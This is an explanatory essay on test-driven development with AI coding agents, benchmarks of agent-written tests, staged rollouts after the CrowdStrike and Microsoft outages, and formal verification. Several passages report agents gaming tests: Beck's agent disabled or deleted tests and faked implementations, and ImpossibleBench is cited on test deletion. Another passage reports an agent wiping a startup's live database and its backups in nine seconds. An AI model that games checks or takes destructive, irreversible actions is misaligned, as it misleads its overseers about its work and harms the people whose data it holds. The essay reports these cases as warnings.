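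### Beck's cycle

Suppose a library charges 20 cents for each day a book is late, up to 5 euros. A programmer following Beck starts with one test, which expects a fee of 60 cents for a book that is three days late. It fails because there is no fee function yet. The programmer makes it pass in the quickest way, perhaps with a function that contains only `return 60`. A second test expects 200 cents for ten days and fails, so the programmer replaces the 60 with `days * 20`. A third expects 500 cents for 40 days, gets 800, and leads to this:

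```
def fee(days):
    return min(days * 20, 500)
```

The programmer then tidies the code, for example by giving names to the 20 and the 500, and reruns the tests to check that it still works.

Programmers call these stages red, green and refactor, the first two after the colors in which testing tools show failures and passes. In *Canon TDD*, Beck recommends listing the situations to cover, then turning them into tests one at a time. He was answering critics who object to writing all the tests before any code, which he doesn't advise. In *AoAD2 Practice*, Shore describes TDD as a series of predictions. The programmer predicts that the new test will fail in a particular way, then that the new code will make it pass, and stops to investigate whenever a prediction is wrong.

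Supporters of test-driven development expect fewer defects, since almost every behavior has a test from the start. They also expect better design, because a programmer who calls a function before writing it has to think about how other code will use it. Finally, the tests serve as a specification made of examples that anyone can run.

Trials of TDD have mostly measured defects and speed because design is hard to score. Seemann considers TDD the most scientific way of developing software that he knows. He says the most common mistake in TDD is failing to write a test, which leaves a gap in the specification.

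### Trials with programmers

*Realizing Quality Improvement Through Test Driven Development* (Nagappan, Maximilien and colleagues, 2008) provides the best-known evidence in favor of TDD. It compares three teams at Microsoft and one at IBM each with a similar project in the same organization that did not use TDD. The table shows how many fewer defects per line the TDD teams had before release, and how much longer managers thought the work took because of TDD.

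| Team | Reduction in defects | Extra development time |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, device drivers | 39% | 15–20% |
| Microsoft, Windows | 62% | 25–35% |
| Microsoft, MSN | 76% | 15% |
| Microsoft, Visual Studio | 91% | 20–25% |

*The Effects of Test-Driven Development on External Quality and Productivity* (Rafique and Mišić, 2013) combined the results of 27 studies. On average, TDD improved quality slightly and had little or no effect on productivity. The quality gain and the productivity loss were both much larger in industrial studies than in academic ones.

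*A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process* (Fucci, Erdogmus and colleagues, 2017) examined which part of TDD accounts for its effects. The study used 82 recordings of how 39 professional programmers worked on small programming tasks. It measured how often tests came before code, how long each cycle of testing and coding took, how much the cycles varied in length, and how much effort went into refactoring.

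Programmers who worked in short, even cycles of coding and testing produced more correct code and got more done. Whether they wrote the test or the code first made no important difference. Programmers who refactored more had worse results, possibly because they mixed refactoring with other changes. These results suggest that writing a few lines of code and then a test works about as well as writing the test first, and that both work better than coding all morning and testing in the afternoon. But good programmers may simply tend to work in short, steady steps, in which case telling others to do the same might not help much.

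### Why the case studies and experiments disagree

The case studies compared TDD teams with teams that may have tested much less, so some of the improvement probably came from having more tests. In controlled experiments, the comparison group usually writes tests too, but later. Rafique and Mišić found larger quality gains in academic studies where the TDD group put much more effort into testing than the comparison group did. In a 2005 experiment by Hakan Erdogmus and colleagues, students who wrote tests first wrote more of them. The minimum quality of a program rose with its number of tests, whether the student wrote the tests before or after the code.

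The length of the work also matters. Regression tests help product teams months later, when someone changes the code. Most experiments last only a few hours, so they miss this benefit. Consistent with this, Rafique and Mišić found that quality improved more on larger tasks.

The case studies also had no random assignment, so the teams that took up a demanding practice may have had better programmers or a more careful manager. Their figures for extra time are only estimates. In experiments, many participants are new to TDD and may not follow it. MOOC.fi's *Chapter 1*, from an online course on TDD, cites a 2017 study in which only 12 percent of developers who claimed to practice TDD actually did.

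A team that tests little can therefore reasonably expect TDD to reduce defects but slow development somewhat. There is little evidence that writing tests before code would help a team that already tests in small steps.

### A failing test as an instruction

A failing test settles some of the details that an instruction like "Add late fees" leaves open. It names the function and gives an input and the expected result.

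Willison, in *Red/green TDD*, calls test-first development "a fantastic fit for coding agents" because it guards against code that doesn't work and code that nobody needs. He tells agents to "use red/green TDD", which he says every good model interprets as an instruction to write the tests, confirm that they fail and then write the code. He insists on seeing the failure because a test that passes before the agent has done anything can't show that the new code works. He also thinks the time needed to write and update tests is no longer an excuse for skipping them, since an agent can do it in minutes. His advice is based on experience, and he gives no measurements.

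Beck has also used TDD with agents. In *Augmented Coding* (2025), he describes building a library in Rust and Python for B+ trees, a data structure that databases use to keep records in order. *Kent Beck's TDD System Prompt* (spilist, 2025) copies his standing instructions from that essay. In them, Beck told the agent to take the next test from a plan whenever he said "go", implement it, and write only enough code to make it pass.

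Beck had to watch the agent closely. Aktagon's *Augmented Coding* (2025), a summary of the essay, lists three signs he learned to recognize that the agent was going wrong: it added needless loops, built features he hadn't asked for, or disabled or deleted tests. A person practicing TDD has little reason to delete a failing test, since the test is there to help them. But an agent trying to get a passing run can delete the test as a shortcut, and ImpossibleBench showed how often some models do this.

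In *Genie Wants to Leap*, Beck links this behavior to large restructurings. Small changes pile up until the agent can't get the program working again, and then it deletes tests or fakes the implementation. He recommends keeping the old and new versions side by side and testing at every step, so there is always a working program to go back to.

The instruction to write "only enough code" also has a drawback, because an agent that obeys it leaves out anything missing from the plan. One of Fawcett's agents did this when it rebuilt only the parts of an online shop that had visible tests. Beck could add to his plan when he noticed gaps because he was following the work.

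### Experiments with agents

In a 2024 study by Mathews and Nagappan, cited in *Leveraging Test Driven Development with Large Language Models* (2025), models solved more benchmark problems when the prompt included test cases along with the task. Those tests came from the benchmark, so they gave the models extra information about what the program should do, which an agent doesn't get when it writes its own tests.

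Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, found no clear benefit from these self-written tests. They compared runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified with and without a change to the prompt. In the changed prompt, they told two models to write at least one new test file and two others to write none.

| Model | Instruction | Solved before | Solved after | Change in input tokens |
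|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the differences in solved tasks was statistically significant. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files on only 2.4 percent of tasks before the change and on almost all of them afterward. It then solved 27 tasks it had failed before and failed 27 it had solved. The two models that stopped writing tests used much less computation, although the study can't rule out that Kimi K2 Thinking's solve rate fell by as much as 6 percentage points.

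The agents' test files help explain this result. They contained several times as many statements that print a value as assertions that check one. The agents mostly used the files to see what the program did, which they can also do without writing a test. The study didn't require them to write tests before the fix, so it provides little evidence about strict TDD.

*TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) found that telling a model to write tests first made it break more existing tests. The researchers gave 100 SWE-bench Verified issues to Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small open model. With ordinary instructions, its patches broke 562 of 9,245 tests that had passed before, or 6.1 percent. With a TDD procedure in the prompt, they broke 799 of 8,040, or 9.9 percent. The model solved 31 percent of the issues either way. When the researchers also supplied a map of which existing tests belonged to which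 files, the share of broken tests fell to 1.8 percent.

A handful of patches produced most of these differences. Under the TDD instructions, two patches broke every test and accounted for 251 failures. The model had produced no patches for those two issues under ordinary instructions. Without those two patches, the TDD figure would be 7.0 percent. A single issue accounts for 310 of the 407 failures that the map seemed to prevent. The share of patches that broke at least one test was 30 percent with ordinary instructions and 33 percent in both other versions. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that TDD instructions helped this model, and only weak evidence that they did harm.

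Alonso and colleagues suggest that the long procedure crowded information about the code out of the model's limited context, and that stronger models might not have this problem. They recommend telling an agent which tests to run instead of how to do TDD.

The most positive result is in *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026), where an agent built web applications from written requirements and a model acting as tester reported what failed. With Claude Sonnet in both roles, accuracy rose from a baseline of 67.8 percent, gaining 16.8 points when the agents worked incrementally and 15.5 points when they tested the whole project. The small difference suggests that short steps, which mattered for Fucci's programmers, mattered less here. With Qwen3.5 in both roles, accuracy did not improve consistently. Its test verdicts were often wrong, so the developing agent tried to repair things that worked and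 used up its attempts before reaching the real defects.

Another experiment supports Willison's advice to watch the test fail. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, a small Qwen model wrote a script to reproduce each bug, and the harness ran it twice, once with the model's patch and once without it. If the script passed both times, the harness gave the patch no credit. The full search method solved 52.8 percent of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 47.4 percent without the second run. Eight independent attempts solved 46.8 percent and took about twice as many steps as the full method.

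Somebody needs to see the test fail without the change, but this check can come after the agent has written the code. That fits Fucci and colleagues' finding that the order of writing tests and code made little difference by itself. TDD makes the check hard to forget, but a harness can also enforce it.

Enforcing a rule is safer than trusting an agent to follow a standing instruction. Developers often write rules such as "tests first" in a file that the agent loads at the start of each session. *Do They Do as They Are Told* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared such files with 6,541 agent-written commits in 268 projects. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but they followed some consistently and others almost never. A commit that contains both a test and its code doesn't show which came first, so a team that cares about the order needs a record of the test failing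 before the code was written.

### One misreading in both the test and the code

Suppose the library is closed on Sundays and charges only for days when it is open, but the written rule says "20 cents for each day late". An agent following TDD takes this to mean calendar days and writes a test that expects 60 cents for a book due on Friday and returned on Monday. The test fails, the agent writes the code, and the test passes, even though the right fee is 40 cents.

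The agent followed the prescribed order, but its test and code were based on the same misreading, as with the online shop's discount. Seeing the test fail showed that it could fail, but not that 60 was the right number.

Agents often get the expected behavior wrong when they write tests for bug reports. *REAgent* (2026) counted a generated test as correct if it reproduced the bug on the old code and passed on the developers' fix. Only 13 percent of tests were correct when models wrote them directly. The figure was between 23 and 46 percent, depending on the model and benchmark, when models first worked out structured requirements from the report. Even these tests helped agents fix more bugs, which suggests that a test can be a useful clue when it is too unreliable to use for accepting or rejecting a patch.

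### SpecGuardBench: checks that copy the program

*SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured whether agents can turn a written requirement into a reliable check. The benchmark has 291 tasks from 13 open-source Python projects. Each task gives the agent one requirement, the project's code and a program that is supposed to meet the requirement. The agent has to write checks and situations in which to run them.

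The researchers then ran the checks on programs the agent hadn't seen. One violated the requirement in a way that the project's own tests had missed. Others met the requirement but differed from the original in ways the requirement allowed. The researchers called a set of checks faithful if it rejected the bad program and accepted all the good ones.

| Agent's model | Caught the violation | Rejected a correct program | Faithful |
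|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% |

A check can reject a correct program. In an invented example, a library wants a list of overdue books, in any order. The program the agent saw sorts them by title, so the agent's check requires that order and would reject an equally correct program that sorts by date.

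In a second experiment, on 100 of the tasks, the researchers gave the agents the faulty program as the example. The share of faithful checks fell by 19 to 31 percentage points, even though the researchers had told the agents to follow the requirement and not the program. Claude Opus 5 caught 66 percent of the violations when it saw a correct program, but 33 percent when it saw the faulty one. With the faulty program as the example, its checks also rejected the original correct program on 31 percent of the tasks.

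This is the best argument for having agents write tests first. A programmer who tests code an hour after writing it still remembers what it was meant to do, which may be why it made so little difference whether Fucci's professionals wrote tests first or last. An agent that starts from finished code tends to treat what that code does as correct. The benchmark didn't include a version with no program to look at, so it can't show how much better the checks would have been without one.

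The violations in SpecGuardBench are harder to catch than average, because the researchers kept only those the existing tests had missed. They could try only a few correct programs per task, so some checks that passed as faithful would probably reject other correct programs.

### TestSuiteBench: correct tests that miss too much

*TestSuiteBench* comes closer to test-first work because its agents never see the program. They get a detailed specification, typically over 5,000 words long, for one of 165 command-line applications and have to write a complete test suite. The researchers ran each suite on the real application, where its tests should pass, and on an average of 74 faulty versions, each breaking one requirement.

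Claude Opus 5 wrote the strongest suites, and 96.1 percent of its tests passed on the real application, so few of them contradicted the specification. But its suites caught only 55.5 percent of the faulty versions. GPT-6 Astra's suites caught 50.1 percent, and those of the other four models caught between 19 and 38 percent.

The weaker suites were often too small and left out combinations of inputs. For example, a faulty version of ast-grep, a code search tool that accepts several files at once, ignored every file after the first. Claude's tests searched two files and caught the fault, while GPT-5.6 Sol's searched only one and missed it. In another case, the tool produced a script for the wrong command-line program, and Claude's test passed because it checked only that the script was long and mentioned certain commands.

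Unclear specifications don't seem to be the main reason. When GPT-5.6 Sol could also run the real application, 98 percent of its tests were valid, but it still caught only 38 percent of the faults. But on 30 applications, replacing the detailed specification with the developers' own shorter documentation cut Sol's score from 25.5 to 4.0 percent.

The researchers conclude that agents can build software they can't verify, since programs that the same models wrote from these specifications passed up to 93 percent of the reference tests. That comparison makes the gap between building and verifying look larger than it is. Most of the faulty versions fail only one test in a suite of several hundred, so a test suite has to be very thorough to catch them. The faulty versions also don't reflect how common different faults are in practice. Still, a developer who sees hundreds of valid tests pass could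 easily believe the program has been checked more thoroughly than it has.

### Giving the tests to a separate agent

One agent can write the tests from the specification while another writes the code, with neither seeing the other's work. If only one of them interprets the rule as charging for Sundays at the library, the test fails and the disagreement shows that the rule is unclear. Seemann, who used to be skeptical of agents checking agents, now notes that people who divide the work this way report good results.

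Having the same agent review its own work achieves much less. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, the model reviewed its patch up to three times and was told to assume that the patch was wrong. Between 78 and 85 percent of these reviews changed no code.

Test suites from different models can also miss the same faults. TestSuiteBench combined the suites of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude's suites alone missed about 46 percent of the faults, and the other two models' suites each missed about 62 percent. If the misses were independent, the combined suites would have missed about 18 percent (0.46 × 0.62 × 0.62 ≈ 0.18), but they missed 41 percent. A team may therefore gain little by adding a second or third model. The overlap doesn't prove that the models are similar, because some faults are hard for anyone to catch.

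Somebody also has to decide which is right when the test and the code disagree. Only the library can answer the question about Sundays, for example. In SpecGuardBench's experiment with faulty programs, agents' own checks often rejected the program they were given. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 nearly always treated the checks as wrong, while GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly always treated the program as wrong. Each habit is right in some cases and wrong in others.

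### Asking people to approve tests

TiCoder, a 2024 system that Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues describe in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, asks the user such questions. A model writes several candidate programs for a request, along with some tests. The system picks a test on which the candidates disagree and asks the user whether that test is correct. It then discards the programs that conflict with the answer and may ask about another test.

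In the library example, suppose six of ten candidate programs charge 60 cents for the book returned on Monday and four charge 40. The system asks whether 60 cents is correct. The librarian says no, and the system discards those six. A question about a book returned on time would not help choose among the programs, because all ten charge nothing.

In a study with 15 programmers, those using TiCoder were significantly more likely to judge correctly whether a model's code was right, and they found the work less taxing. The researchers also tested the method with four models on two sets of short Python problems, replacing the user with a program that always answered correctly. Within five questions, the share of problems where the model's first suggestion was correct rose by an average of 46 percentage points. The gain would be smaller with real users, who make mistakes, and with today's models,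 which would start from a much higher score on such short problems.

The method works only if the candidate programs give different results. If all ten wrongly charge for Sundays, the system has no basis for choosing a test that includes a Sunday, and the librarian could catch the mistake only if such a test happened to come up.

People also can't approve every test in a large program. The applications in TestSuiteBench have a median of 679 reference tests, and in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests*, Claude Code typically wrote more than seven times as many tests as human developers had. A team could ask people to check only the tests on which separate agents disagree and a short list of examples for the rules where mistakes would do the most harm. For the library, that list might have ten lines, each with a due date, a return date and a fee, much like the customer-readable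 tests that Vaccari wants.

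## The CrowdStrike update: staged rollout and monitoring after release

Some faults will reach users no matter how many test cases people approve. The last safeguard is staged rollout, in which a company releases a change to a small share of users first, monitors the results, and withdraws the change if something goes wrong. On 19 July 2024, in a failure that did not involve AI, the security software company CrowdStrike released a faulty update without this step. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at airlines and hospitals.

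### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

CrowdStrike's customers run a program called a sensor, which watches their computers for signs of an attack. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where one bad memory access can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike regularly sends out files of new patterns that let the sensor recognize new attacks without a new version of the program.

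In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a type of pattern for attacks that abuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the file that defined the new type, which gave each pattern 21 fields, and the sensor's code, which supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

In a smaller, made-up example, each pattern has three fields (the program, the pipe and the user), but the sensor supplies only the program and the pipe. If the user field is a wildcard, which accepts anything, this causes no trouble because the sensor has nothing to compare. If the field contains "administrator" instead, the sensor tries to read a third value that doesn't exist, and reads whatever is in memory after the second.

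Until 19 July, every pattern of the new type that CrowdStrike sent out had a wildcard in its 21st field. That day it sent out two more, one of which had a specific criterion there. The next time Windows notified a sensor of communication between programs, the sensor read past the end of its list and the computer crashed. The sensor starts early when Windows boots, so many computers crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the machines by hand.

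### Why the checks passed it

CrowdStrike had tested the new type of pattern with 12 automated test cases. Employees had chosen the test patterns by hand and put a wildcard in the 21st field every time. A stress test used a pattern that matched any value, so it didn't test a specific value in that field either. The first few pattern files sent to customers worked because they also had a wildcard there.

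Another program, the validator, checked each new pattern before release. It used the definition file as its oracle, but that file mistakenly listed 21 fields, so the validator found nothing wrong with the July patterns.

CrowdStrike had run the first pattern of the new type on test machines, but not every later one. If it had loaded the July file on a single Windows computer, that computer would very probably have crashed.

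Reading the July change would have helped much less. The new pattern followed the definition, so a reviewer would have found the fault only by comparing that definition with code the company had released five months earlier. A careful reviewer in February could have counted the fields, but a program counts more reliably, and CrowdStrike wrote an automated check of the count on the day of the crash.

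CrowdStrike sent the file everywhere at once because it did not stage the release of pattern files. New versions of the sensor went through long testing, including Microsoft's certification program. But the company classed pattern files as "configuration data", not code, and designed them so that it could respond quickly to new threats. The distinction made no difference to customers, because the data triggered a fault already in the code.

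Within weeks CrowdStrike had corrected the number of values and made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it. It added tests with a specific value in every field and began testing every new pattern. It also hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code. New pattern files now go first to a small "canary" group and then to successively larger groups, called rings. After each step CrowdStrike waits and studies the telemetry, the measurements that the sensors send back.

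### How a staged rollout works

Suppose an agent rewrites the online shop's discount code. A staged rollout might go like this:

1. A developer puts the new code behind a feature flag, a setting that the program checks to choose between the old and new code. While the flag is off, customers still get the old code.
2. The team turns the flag on for its own staff, then for 1 percent of customers. The program chooses them by calculating a number from each account's ID, so a customer doesn't switch between versions from one click to the next.
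3. Monitoring software compares these customers with a control group, other randomly chosen customers who still get the old code. A comparison with last week would be less reliable, because a holiday sale or a network fault can change the error rate for everyone.
4. If the first group has clearly more errors, longer delays or fewer completed orders, the software turns the flag off. Otherwise the team raises the share to 5 percent, then 25, then 100, waiting at each stage.

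Turning off a flag takes seconds, whereas installing an older version of a program on thousands of servers can take much longer.

If CrowdStrike had first sent its file to a random 0.1 percent of the machines that crashed, and had noticed the failures before sending it to the rest, about 8,500 computers would have gone down instead of 8.5 million. A computer that crashes on every restart can't send an error report, so the company would have had to notice that those computers had stopped connecting. CrowdStrike says the number of connected sensors typically varies by about 1 percent from week to week, so a loss of 0.1 percent would not have stood out in the overall figure. It would have been obvious within minutes in a separate count of the first group.

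A rollout system is also software and can have faults. TechRadar's *Here's why your Microsoft Office stopped working this week* describes an earlier Microsoft outage that involved such a fault. Microsoft normally sends a change to test machines without customer data, then to its own employees, and then to customers, in five rings over several days. A hidden defect made the rollout system misread its instructions and send the change to all the rings at the same time.

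### How long to wait

A team has to watch longer to catch a rarer fault. Suppose the new discount code makes 1 request in 10,000 fail, and the first stage handles 10,000 requests an hour. The chance of at least one failure in the first hour is 1 − 0.9999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 63 percent. After three hours it is 95 percent.

One failure is a useful warning only if requests almost never fail for other reasons. Suppose 0.1 percent fail anyway, because of lost connections and similar problems. Out of n requests, the team then expects 0.001n ordinary failures, and chance makes this number vary with a standard deviation of about √(0.001n). The fault adds another 0.0001n failures. A common rule is to act when the excess reaches three standard deviations:

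0.0001n = 3 × √(0.001n), which gives n = 900,000.

After 900,000 requests, the team expects 900 ordinary failures, give or take 30, and 90 extra ones. At 10,000 requests an hour, that many requests would take 90 hours, or nearly four days. Even then, the total would reach the threshold only about half the time, because it may be a little above or below 990.

The calculation also assumes that the team knows the ordinary failure rate exactly. If the team estimates it from a control group of the same size, chance affects both groups and the wait roughly doubles. A much larger control group avoids most of the extra wait.

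Detecting a fault that is ten times as common takes only a hundredth as many requests. A fault that affects 1 request in 1,000 would stand out after 9,000 requests, in less than an hour. One that affects 1 in 100,000 would take 90 million requests, or more than a year at this rate.

Making the first stage larger shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of customers who run into a rare fault. With 100,000 requests an hour, the team needs 9 hours instead of 90, but the fault causes about 90 failed requests either way. Small stages help most against severe faults like CrowdStrike's, which do a lot of damage before anyone can react.

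A team can detect a faulty update much better by sorting failures by cause. If the new code produces an error message that the old code never did, the team can separate those failures from the 900 ordinary ones, and a single one may be enough to reveal the problem.

Long waits are hard to manage for a team whose agents produce many changes. If it merges 50 changes a day and watches each for 90 hours, it has nearly 190 under observation at once. The team can identify which change is at fault by giving each one a separate flag and its own random group of customers. But a measurement will land more than three standard deviations above its mean by chance about once in 740 checks. A team that checks 20 measurements once for each change would average more than one false alarm a day.

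### What telemetry misses

Error rates reveal little about faults that don't register as errors. Hall (2026), in *AI code quality*, gives the example of an agent that makes a program retry failed payments but leaves out the idempotency key, a unique code that lets a payment service recognize a repeated request. If the first payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, the customer pays twice. The error rate may even fall, because the second attempt succeeds. The shop would have to compare its payments with its orders to notice the duplicate charge.

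Damaged data can go unnoticed in the same way. If new code saves delivery addresses without the apartment number, every request succeeds, and customers start complaining only when parcels go missing. Turning off the flag stops further damage but doesn't restore the lost apartment numbers.

A security hole may cause no unusual telemetry. Code that lets anyone open any file works normally for honest employees, and an attacker has no reason to exploit it during the first stage of a rollout. Even if one does, the requests may look like ordinary use.

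Some harm is also too fast or too permanent for a rollback to help. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) describes an agent that deleted a startup's live database and all its volume backups in April 2026, with a single command that took nine seconds. The agent was acting directly on live data, but a faulty deletion command in a newly released program could do the same. Releasing the program to 1 percent of customers limits the loss to those customers only if the command can't reach anyone else's data. Hall recommends keeping development agents away from live data, and requiring separate permission and a rehearsed recovery for any release that changes stored data.

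### Microsoft's outage of November 2026

A fault can also depend on conditions that don't occur during the rollout. On 12 November 2026, most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, lost access to their mailboxes. The outage lasted from 16:20 UTC that day to 16:10 the next, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden defect in the Windows configuration of the gateway servers that connect users to Exchange Online. Microsoft had introduced the defect in July with an update made specifically for these servers. According to Constantin's *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (2026), the update passed load tests, which imitate heavy traffic, and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

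The defect involved a lock, which lets only one task at a time use a shared part of a program. Under heavy load, so many tasks competed for the lock that the server ran out of processing power and memory and stopped responding. The problem was worse on newer machines because they have more processor cores and run more tasks at once, but Microsoft had concentrated its load tests on weaker machines with fewer cores. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) explains that the test traffic also differed from real traffic.

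North America then reached its busiest hours while nearly 14 percent of the gateway's capacity was out of service. Traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, had also moved to the same gateway about 15 hours earlier. The preliminary report attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated fault, but the final report attributes it to planned maintenance. Microsoft says its servers would normally have coped with all three conditions together.

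With 14 percent of servers missing, each of the others has to handle about 16 percent more traffic (1 / 0.86 ≈ 1.16), and with half missing, each has to handle twice its usual load. When some of the remaining servers stopped responding, the system automatically sent their traffic to the rest, which then failed too. Within two hours, more than 80 percent of the servers were unresponsive. Barriers that should have kept the failure within one region didn't work.

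Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, wrote that rollback, staged release and feature flags could not quickly reverse an update several months old. Teams tend to remove a flag once everyone has the new code, and later changes may depend on that code. Microsoft's engineers had to write a new update that restored the earlier behavior. They started installing it 15 hours after the outage began and brought servers back in batches because waiting traffic kept overwhelming the ones they restarted.

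CrowdStrike's fault had also been dormant for months, but its trigger was in the July file, so the first computers to receive that file would have exposed the fault. Microsoft's trigger was a traffic pattern that appeared long after the release, so even a slow rollout in July could have shown nothing wrong. A load test on the newest servers might have found the defect, if someone had realized that more powerful machines would do worse.

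Woodruff reports that Microsoft ruled out AI agents as a cause. He treats the outage as a baseline, because engineers at a very capable company built and reviewed these systems in the traditional way and the defect still got through. He worries about adding large amounts of unread code to systems that people already struggle to understand.

### Outages linked to AI-written code

Woodruff admits that the strongest objection to his argument is the lack of a known outage caused by AI-written code. The closest candidates are at Amazon. When the *Financial Times* linked outages at Amazon's online store in March 2026 to AI-assisted changes, Amazon replied that none of them resulted from AI-written code. According to Hall, Amazon explained that an engineer had followed advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki.

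Other reporting linked an AI coding tool to an interruption of Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls. Both of Amazon's explanations may be true, but the company sells AI coding tools and so has an interest in not blaming them. An agent's access controls are also part of its harness, so this explanation doesn't make agents look much safer.

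Two automated processes caused the much larger failure of Amazon's cloud in October 2025, according to the published explanation. They interfered with each other's timing and erased the address that other programs used to find one of Amazon's databases. AI-written code was not part of the published cause.

A survey published in October 2026 suggests that incidents linked to AI are common. Undo, which sells debugging tools and commissioned the Coleman Parkes survey, also sponsored this one. It covered 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies in July and August. Of these, 81 percent said that their organization had had an incident or outage linked to its use of AI coding tools in the previous six months (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *AI code causes real world production outages*).

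That figure depends a lot on how many incidents a company has. Suppose a large company has ten incidents in six months, and AI tools play some part in 15 percent of incidents. The chance that at least one of the ten involves AI is 1 − 0.85<sup>10</sup>, or about 80 percent. The survey result could therefore hold even if AI were involved in only a small minority of incidents. "Linked to" is also weaker than "caused by", and at a company where agents write most of the code, almost any incident will have some link to them.

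Incident rates would be more informative. Woodruff cites a Faros finding that incidents per pull request rose by 242.7 percent on teams with high AI adoption. This comes from the same observational data that showed more merges without review, so it has the same limits. Google's DORA research program on software delivery found in 2025 that teams using more AI released more but had less stable software. Woodruff also cites a list of 63 major cloud outages since 2020, most of which began with a change. If agents increase the number of changes and each change stays as risky as before, outages will increase.

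### Releasing agent-written changes

Hall proposes that every pull request explain how the team will detect a faulty change after release and how they will undo it. An agent can draft these explanations, but someone has to check that the measurements exist and that the undo procedure works. Hall also recommends using feature flags and releasing to a small group of users first.

Anthropic followed a similar order with Bun, running the Rust version in Claude Code about two months before the general release. Millions of sessions of real use can expose faults that a test suite misses, but they are less useful for parts of Bun that Claude Code never calls.

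A staged rollout checks how unread code actually behaves, without relying on the agent's understanding of the task. If the agent has misread the discount rule, customers who are wrongly asked to pay full price may complain or leave without ordering. The shop will detect this only if it tracks complaints and abandoned orders and the rollout group is large enough. Orders of exactly 100 euros, the case the agent got wrong, may be too rare to affect the average.

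### Diagnosis after a rollback

Rolling back a change stops the immediate problem but doesn't explain it. If the team still wants the feature, somebody has to find the fault before releasing it again. This may take minutes if the change is ten lines that a colleague reviewed yesterday, but if it is several thousand lines that nobody has read, the team has to either learn what the code does first or ask an agent to find the fault.

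Agents can search logs and code much faster than people, and Sumner's team used them to fix many of Bun's regressions. But 93 percent of the leaders in Undo's survey said that an AI hallucination had led someone to misdiagnose a problem. The figure doesn't show how often this happens, and people misdiagnose problems too. The before-and-after record that Chauhan asks for would show whether a fix based on the diagnosis works.

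Stokel-Walker reports managers' estimates from the survey that 35 percent of AI-generated code reached production before engineers fully understood it, and that engineers spent 16.9 hours a week debugging, compared with 9.8 hours producing code. Mark Williamson, Undo's chief technology officer, argues that an engineer who has to maintain a large piece of generated code may never know it as well as earlier programmers knew the code they had written.

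This matters most when a rollback isn't possible. Users had to wait while Microsoft's engineers worked to understand the defect, because only then could they write an update to remove its effects. HumanLayer's staff had faced a similar situation with three months of unread code.

### Whether users agreed to be the test

Staging a release reduces the number of people who get it first. Hall accepts using live software as a source of feedback but warns against treating customers as the test suite. A company can heed that warning by starting with people who have some say in the matter, such as employees or volunteers who sign up for early versions. Volunteers may not be typical, though. Programmers who like trying new software probably have newer computers than most customers and may be more tolerant of faults.

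CrowdStrike now lets customers choose where and when new pattern files arrive. A hospital can hold a file back until other customers have used it for a day, but it has less protection against new attacks during that day. The delay helps only if other customers run the file first, because if every customer waited a day, they would all receive it at the same time.

A fault may harm people who aren't customers of the company that caused it. Airline passengers had no contract with CrowdStrike and no chance to refuse its update. The severity of the possible harm also matters. A shop can apologize to the 90 customers whose orders failed during its rollout and refund them, but an apology and a refund can't make up for 90 wrong drug doses. A company whose software calculates doses therefore has to find such faults before release, however small the first group is.

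## Verified software with bugs: what proof adds to testing

Formal verification can rule out certain faults for every possible input before release. Someone writes a specification in a precise logical language and a proof that the program meets it, and software called a proof checker checks each step. But the proof covers only the properties in the specification, and it holds only if certain assumptions about the computer and the surrounding software are true.

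### Proving that a function sorts

Suppose a function should put a list of numbers in ascending order. A test might check that it turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3, while a proof can establish that the result is in order for every list. Say the function starts with an empty list and inserts the numbers one at a time, each just before the first larger number, or at the end if there is none. The proof needs to show that an empty list is in order and that inserting a number this way keeps an ordered list in order. It follows that the list is in order after any number of insertions.

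A function that always returns an empty list also meets this specification. Requiring the result to contain the same numbers as the input excludes that function, but still allows one that turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. The specification must also require each number to appear as many times as it does in the input.

The proof treats lists as mathematical objects of any length, but a real computer may run out of memory on a very long list and crash. The proof also assumes that the compiler translates the function correctly.

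Some tools, such as Dafny, search for most of the proof themselves. In others, such as Lean and Rocq, a person or an agent usually writes more of the proof, and a small core program called the kernel checks it.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) report 16 bugs in three verified research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which each keep copies of the same data on several servers. They found the bugs by reading the code and testing it under conditions such as duplicated messages and failed disk operations.

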